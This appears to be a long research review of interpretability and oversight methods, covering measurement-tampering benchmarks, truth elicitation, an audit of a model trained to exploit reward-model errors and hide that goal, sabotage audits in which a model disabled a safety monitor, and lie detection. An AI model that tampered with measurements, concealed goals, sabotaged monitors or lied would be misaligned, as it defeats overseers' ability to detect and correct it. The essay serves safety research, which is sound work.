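| Diamond in a vault | Three printed properties of a Python list | Whether the list still holds a Diamond object | 25,000 |
| Generated stories | What an auditor would find in three checks, as predicted by GPT-4 | Whether the AI in the story really meets its profit target, according to GPT-4 | 3,825 |
| Text properties | Whether a revised text has three properties | Whether the original text meets a certain condition | 5,313 |
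| Function correctness | Results of 5 to 10 test cases | Whether the program is correct | 113,560 |

In one diamond example, the code removes the diamond but leaves a rock of the same hardness, fixes the reported shine at the diamond's value, and makes the vault print "Diamond" regardless of its contents. All three measurements come out positive. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, and they call it a real positive when the diamond is present. They score a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

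Marks classed the benchmark as relaxed DBIC because the developer sees untrusted inputs without true labels. Unlike in the two-classifier problem, a developer given both C1 and C2 could identify C2 by checking which one always agrees with the recorded measurements. The difficulty is producing a classifier that tracks the truth.

The simplest baselines fine-tune a language model to predict whether all the measurements are positive, using either the trusted set alone or both sets. Most of the other techniques start from a model that has learned to predict the measurements, then train a probe, a small linear classifier, on its activations. One of them, probing after concept erasure, resembles SHIFT with retraining. It removes the direction in the activations that separates all-positive cases from the rest, then trains a probe on the trusted set. It finds that direction using the recorded measurements,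 so no person has to interpret anything.

The most successful technique, probing for evidence of tampering, uses failed attempts. If an AI fools one sensor but not another, the measurements disagree, and the developer knows something went wrong. The probe learns to separate these inconsistent cases from trusted ones. The developer hopes it will also respond to successful tampering, where the measurements agree.

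This kind of evidence is one reason Redwood expected tampering to be easier than ELK in general. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about the project, gives another reason. A fake video has to reproduce patterns that a real diamond would cause, so the model may predict those patterns by a different internal route than it uses for a real diamond. The post describes tampering as probably the most important and tractable class of ELK problems. One reader of the post objected that developers could not build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI to do. If so, success on the benchmark would carry over to fewer real problems.

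Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond data. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how these results compare with those of a probe trained on the true labels, calling them close in one place and nowhere near in another. On the stories and text properties, probing for evidence of tampering did best but still did much worse than a probe trained on the true labels. On function correctness, no technique beat the simplest baselines. The text and function datasets contain no cases where a failed tampering attempt leaves strong evidence, which may explain some of the weaker results. None of the datasets came from an AI that was trying to evade detection.

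### The test Marks set for interpretability

In 2024 Marks called for interpretability researchers to set a new record on this benchmark. Marks considered it a good test for the field and worried that tools that failed it would also work poorly elsewhere. No published interpretability method appears to have set a new record.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two of the datasets and found that the original technique, probing for evidence of tampering, still performed best. It scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories, up from the 0.95 and 0.86 that Redwood had reported. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in training explain the gain and warn against comparing the two sets of numbers directly. Their own method, ACE, came within 0.01 on the diamonds without using any untrusted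 measurements. ACE works like DivDis but trains its classifiers to disagree only on the inputs where they already disagree most, so it isn't an interpretability method. The leading probe does use activations, but nobody has to understand what it has found, so its success is little evidence that people can oversee a model by understanding its reasoning.

The closest related evidence comes from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), a paper from the nonprofit EleutherAI. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name such as Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name such as Bob. They trained detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could flag the faulty rule on hard questions with new names. The detectors'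 inputs included activations, SAE features and estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer.

The best average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral but only 0.791 on Llama, both from a detector that used plain activations and had access to unlabeled test data. No detector worked on all models and tasks. The SAEs came from the original models rather than the fine-tuned ones, which may have put the SAE-based approach at a disadvantage. In EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of the methods based on estimated effects consistently beat detectors that used only activations.

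### Finding the truth without labels

Another response to ELK is to look for truth directly in a model's activations. In unsupervised elicitation, the developer uses no correct labels. In easy-to-hard generalization, the developer trains on labeled easy questions and hopes the result carries over to hard ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study with coauthors at Anthropic, tested both approaches on data that resemble the hard cases more closely than the usual benchmarks do.

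One of the methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS), shows why the problem persists. It presents each statement twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and trains a probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. In its original form, training minimizes

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. A probe that perfectly tracks truth has p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for a true statement and the reverse for a false one, so its loss is 0. A probe that perfectly tracks what a smart human would accept also has a loss of 0. Which probe CCS finds depends on how prominently the model represents each signal.

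Canavan and colleagues tested this with signals they could check. For each school-level math problem, they showed Llama 3.1 8B a correct and an incorrect solution and added a character who agreed with one of them at random. Adding the character lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers also tested whether the methods could identify factually correct political statements, using statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. The answers from every method except ensembles of one type of probe matched political leaning better than factual correctness.

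The researchers also varied the mix of training examples, since real data may contain very little bad behavior. One task was to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The imbalance could not affect a probe trained only on easy number comparisons, which reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one. On math solutions, probes trained only on correct examples did worse than those trained on balanced data, but the researchers were surprised that probes trained only on incorrect examples did about as well or better.

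The third challenge mixed math solutions with political value judgments that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the math and middling scores to the value judgments. Some methods ranked the math solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but in every case the math accounted for less than 60% of the variation in scores, where 50% would mean equal confidence on both.

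The two "hopes" were to combine many probes, on the theory that at least one would track the truth, and to train a probe on unlabeled hard questions and labeled easy ones together. Both sometimes helped, but not reliably. The results may overstate how well the unsupervised probes work, because the researchers used the true labels to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true". They did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model, or models that deliberately hide what they know.

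Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no labels to check the answers against. SHIFT-style inspection might catch a probe that had learned political leaning, because a person can recognize that politics is irrelevant to factual accuracy. A probe that had learned what smart people believe would be much harder to catch.

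## Later work at Anthropic and on whole language models

Marks leads the Cognitive Oversight team in Anthropic's Alignment Science group. The team pursues the cognition-based oversight that motivated DBIC. One of its problems is detecting lies that are hard to recognize from a model's inputs and outputs, according to *Samuel Marks*, his profile from MATS, a mentorship program for new AI safety researchers. The team uses white-box methods, which read a model's internals, and black-box methods, such as finding good ways to question a model about its motives.

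DBIC has four conditions: two classifiers are given, they agree on the available data, no label that would separate them is available, and the intended task is stated. None of the later studies meets all four, partly because whole language models almost never agree exactly.

### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

The closest descendant of SHIFT is concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. Marks was a coauthor, but most of the authors worked outside Anthropic. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. CAFT starts from directions in the model's activations that seem to represent unwanted concepts, and removes them while the model is being fine-tuned. If the directions v₁ to vₖ are perpendicular and of length 1, the activations h become

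h′ = h − (h·v₁)v₁ − … − (h·vₖ)vₖ

The model can't use those directions, so it has to fit the training data some other way. SHIFT repairs a classifier that has already learned the wrong signal, while CAFT tries to stop a model from learning it.

The researchers tried CAFT on three tasks. Two used multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue in the training data. The third was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. CAFT cut harmful answers about tenfold without changing the training data or making the model worse at the task it was trained on.

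This keeps two of DBIC's conditions, a known goal and no data that separate the good generalization from the bad, but drops the pair of models. As with the biographies, the data are left out only by choice, since anyone can ask the model an unrelated question and see that the answer is harmful. In *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, Hua counted CAFT among the promising follow-ups to SHIFT that used more complex data, but still considered the settings fairly artificial.

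### A model with a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) studied unwanted goals rather than unwanted concepts. The researchers built a model with a secret objective and asked other researchers to find it.

The objective involved reward models, which imitate human judgment when scoring a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, and the researchers concluded that it had learned a general goal of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. They trained it never to admit having this goal.

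This setup contains a DBIC-like problem. A model with 47 unrelated bad habits would fit the same training examples as a model with one goal that explains them all. The designers could distinguish the two by testing the five held-out errors, but the auditors did not know that a list of such errors existed. The game was easier than DBIC in that the odd behavior, such as putting chocolate in a sushi recipe, was visible and only the reason for it was hidden. But the auditors had no second model to compare and did not know in advance what kind of flaw to look for.

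Four teams investigated the model. After a period of open-ended work, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviors and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviors with the same cause. The three teams with access to the model's training data succeeded, and the fourth, which lacked access, failed. The decisive step was finding the small set of documents about reward models, because a team could then read the whole list there or ask the model for it.

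Sparse autoencoders helped, though it is unclear how much. One researcher on the best-performing team found the documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a prompt about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. Anthropic later found that using the same prompt to search the training data for text with a similar meaning was equally effective, which weakened the initial impression that the team had extracted knowledge the model was hiding.

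The autoencoder did better starting from a recipe the model wrote for a chocolate omelette. Searching the training data for similar text only turned up more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were related to reward-model errors, and switching these on and off showed that they were partly responsible for the chocolate. DBIC requires this kind of evidence, which connects an answer to the reason behind it. Still, Anthropic did not conclude that interpretability helps audits in practice. The study involved only one model and four teams, and a real flaw may not come with documents that explain it.

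Hua remarked that this work is "not very similar to SHIFT". The difference matters for DBIC because a person using SHIFT knows the task and checks each influential feature against it, whereas an auditor has no such standard and has to guess what would count as suspicious.

Some of the black-box methods worked too. The model had been trained not to reveal its secret in the assistant's turns, but when the researchers had it write the user's turns as well, those sometimes contained pointed questions about the secret. Training the model against this method might make the method fail, as the original training did with direct questions.

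Human audits take a lot of researchers' time, so Anthropic began to automate them. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, introduced AI agents that carry out audits and used games like this one to test whether the agents find the problems a model has.

### Putting activations into words

The team without training data had failed, and the usefulness of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also depended on training data. In earlier work with auditing agents, an SAE helped when researchers trained it on text that included the documents about reward models, but not when they trained it on other text. It might therefore have been an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents.

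Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to remove that dependence. Marks is the last author. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations h at one token and writes a few short paragraphs, z. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to recover h. Training reduces the average squared error

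L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a closer reconstruction. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstruction that always equals h̄ scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their reconstructions did not capture 20–40% of the variance.

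This objective does not require the text to make sense to a person. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the scores rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. They also checked whether the two parts had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

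They then returned to the model with the hidden objective. The NLA started from the altered model's weights, as it would in a real audit, but its training text contained none of the documents about reward models. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could talk to the model and read the NLA's explanations. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias. Agents with an NLA could identify the root cause without access to training data, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably. SAEs trained on the same generic text did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that connected those habits.

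The result has some weaknesses. The researchers placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the old rules had undervalued it. That seems fair, but it makes the results hard to compare with earlier audits. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of bad habits that agents found. When agents could search only the part of the training data that contained the documents, the search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

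This audit withholds a different kind of data than DBIC does. The agent cannot see the training documents, but it can provoke the bad behavior as often as it likes and recognize it as odd. It lacks an explanation for the behavior, whereas the solver in the hard version of DBIC also has no odd behavior to observe.

### False readings

An NLA's explanations are easy to read, but many of their details are wrong. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims did not become rarer with training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred across several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tended to hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to verify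 individual claims.

All of these tests concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. An overseer needs claims about what the model believes or intends, and there is nothing to check those against. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might infer a plausible motive that the activations do not contain, which a linear probe is much less able to do.

The researchers treat an explanation as a lead and confirm it in some other way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model persistently treated Russian as the user's first language. This led the researchers to suspect that faulty training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples.

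In another test, the instructions to Opus 4.6 included a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations made it give odd numbers more often than adding a random direction did. So the explanation reflected something the model was using. The setup was fragile, and the original behavior apparently could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface.

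The test most relevant to DBIC looked for whether models notice they are being evaluated, which Marks had hoped interpretability could reveal. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged it if any of the explanations referred to a test. They flagged 4% of transcripts from real coding work, and more than 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never said it suspected a test. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic generally lowered the rate.

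The measure is rough, and on an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, it flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading the model's own words did. A well-behaved model may also recognize a test, so an overseer still has to show that the model's good behavior depends on that recognition.

### What a behavioral audit can catch

Unlike these methods, the audits in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) relied mainly on what models do and write. The researchers made three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that sabotaged Anthropic's work, and used two benign versions for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each audit. Bowman, who did not know which models were which, then had two hours to review the results.

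Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. Working alone, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always noted the other two models' sabotage in its summaries of individual transcripts, but left it out of its overall reports. Average scores did not help identify the saboteurs either, because the benign models also misbehaved in various erratic ways.

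Like DBIC, this audit had several models to compare, but their behavior was not matched. The saboteurs were hard to tell from the benign models on most work unrelated to Anthropic. However, the agent could create situations in which they behaved differently, and a person could see which behavior was bad without interpretability tools. In one transcript, a saboteur "fixed" a crashing safety monitor by emptying its lists of warning signs.

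Treutlein and colleagues say that the saboteurs did not try to evade the audit. They suggest harder tests with models that hide their goals, recognize evaluations, or do slightly worse work that looks like honest error. Each test would bring the audit closer to DBIC, and the slightly worse work would be especially hard for a person to detect by reading transcripts.

The audits of the hidden objective are also limited because they all used essentially one model. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviors, which should make it easier to test whether a tool works on more than one model.

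### Asking models whether they lied

Lie detection comes closer to the hard cases, because a lie can look exactly like an honest answer to someone who does not know the truth. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a November 2025 study from Marks's group, compared methods in five settings where models say things they apparently believe to be false, and simple methods did best. Fine-tuning on general honesty data raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%. Asking a model separately whether its own statement was a lie gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88.

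These black-box methods work surprisingly well, even though several of the models had been trained to lie. But the researchers knew which statements were false, so they could score every method. Marks also concluded from this and related work that training a model to be honest carries over to new situations only if the training includes questions on which the model would otherwise have lied. The model learns nothing about honesty from questions it already answers honestly, just as a classifier in DBIC cannot learn which signal to use from the ambiguous biographies. To build a useful training set, someone has to know the truth in cases where the model would lie.

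Later results were less encouraging. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labeled examples from 12 settings, including some where models deny abilities they have or change an answer to agree with the user. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. On the kinds of lie included in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it was only around 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking without fine-tuning. The detectors seem to have learned what each setting looks like, again an unintended signal that happened to match the labels.

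A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98–0.99 with simple prompting, so I am less pessimistic about detection in general than about fine-tuned detectors. But the labels are a problem for both. About a quarter of the original labels changed when Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review them. A model may contradict itself because it is confused or playing a role.

*Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, found a similar problem in models that researchers had deliberately trained to lie. Many of these models may not believe the opposite of what they say. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might produce the words by reflex. Neither would be a lie, so a lie detector that doesn't flag the claim has not necessarily failed. Cooney, Africa and Irving built 13 new models whose hidden beliefs could be verified in the models' written reasoning. These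 provide a better test, though it leaves out models whose beliefs never appear in writing.

### Whether evidence from internals would persuade anyone

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that even if one of these tools worked on a model whose behavior gave nothing away, few people would act on the result. If a well-tested tool reported that a proposed action would have terrible consequences, but people still could not see why after hearing the explanation, a company would probably not withdraw a valuable model on that basis, according to the post. It argues that convincing evidence has to rest at least partly on behavior that many people can understand.

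The post still describes uses for a model's internals. Studying them can lead researchers to an input on which the model does something plainly bad, or help explain bad behavior that someone has already seen. Researchers could use a robust detector to test ways of preventing misalignment, and staff who trust it could take more precautions. A company could also commit in advance to act on certain findings.

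Marks's view of interpretability fits well with most of these uses. In the 2025 discussion of disappointing SAE results, Marks wrote that complete and highly accurate interpretability might not be much more useful than a vague, approximate kind. On this view, if interpretability is ever going to be useful, the approximate kind should already be useful. Marks was therefore content to think of SAEs as a clustering method with a loose connection to what the model computes. Marks was impressed that the biographies experiment removed a known signal without labeled data that isolated it, and did not think the success of word deletion undermined the basic argument.

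The audits partly support Marks. Even when an NLA gets names and quotations wrong, its output can still lead an auditor to investigate reward models, and the auditor can then test the idea by watching what the model does. The omelette evidence even partly meets Redwood's standard, because anyone can see whether the chocolate disappears when a feature is switched off.

I doubt approximate tools will be enough to elicit latent knowledge, because a rough description could fit "true" and "what a smart person would believe" equally well. Redwood's objection is also strongest here, because the people who need convincing cannot check the answer themselves.

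How much this matters depends on the decision. If two classifiers score equally well and one looks suspicious inside, weak evidence is enough reason to choose the other, because almost nothing is lost by doing so. Withdrawing a profitable model that has never visibly done anything wrong is much more expensive, and I expect a company would want more evidence than an explanation of the model's activations.
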